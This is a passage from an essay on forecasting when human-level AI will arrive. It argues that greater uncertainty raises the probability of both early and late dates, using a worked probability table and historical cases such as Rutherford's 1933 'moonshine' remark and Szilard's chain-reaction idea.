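People often conclude from arguments like Popper's that human-level AI must be a long way off. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". People who commit it infer from the fact that a forecast could be wrong that nothing unusual will happen soon. He was writing about Cotra's critics, many of whom dismissed her forecast because her model was so uncertain. The model did have a serious error, but correcting it made the forecast date earlier.

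A simple calculation shows what greater uncertainty does. Suppose two forecasters both think that human-level AI is as likely to arrive within 20 years as after that, and that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. One of them is fairly confident and the other is not:

| 80% range for the wait | Chance of AI within 5 years | Chance of waiting more than 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 38 years | 0.3% | 0.3% |
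| 6 to 72 years | 8% | 8% |

The less confident forecaster gives more probability to very late dates, but also about thirty times as much to AI arriving within five years. Someone who becomes less certain because they accept Popper's argument should therefore raise the probability of both very early and very late dates. To move the middle of their range, they would need evidence that AI is harder or easier than they had thought.

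A legitimate argument for later dates is easy to confuse with this one. If human-level AI requires both brain-equivalent hardware and an idea that nobody has had, it will arrive only when both exist. Anyone who expected AI as soon as the hardware was ready should then expect it later. But this delay follows from a specific, disputable claim about what AI requires. Someone who is unsure whether AI needs a new idea should expect a smaller delay on average, and general uncertainty about the future doesn't imply any particular delay.

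New ideas can also reduce the hardware that AI needs, as the designs that followed AlexNet did for image recognition. McCarthy and Yudkowsky thought that a good enough program might need much less computing power than people assume. Unforeseen discoveries could therefore make AI arrive before or after the date predicted from hardware.

Maynard Smith wrote that biologists near the end of their careers tend to claim that the problems they haven't solved are insoluble, and he thought Popper was too quick to put the origin of life and of consciousness perhaps forever beyond science. This habit may make late dates seem safer than they are. An unsolved problem may look much the same shortly before someone solves it as it did decades earlier. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report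 of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction within weeks. Such stories show that a missing idea need not take long to find, but people remember them because they are striking, so they can't tell us how often experts are too pessimistic.

Deutsch accepted this about AI. Although he thought the field had made no progress, he ended his 2012 essay by agreeing with the optimists that only one idea might be missing. He thought it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had, but gave no reason why someone couldn't have it the following year.
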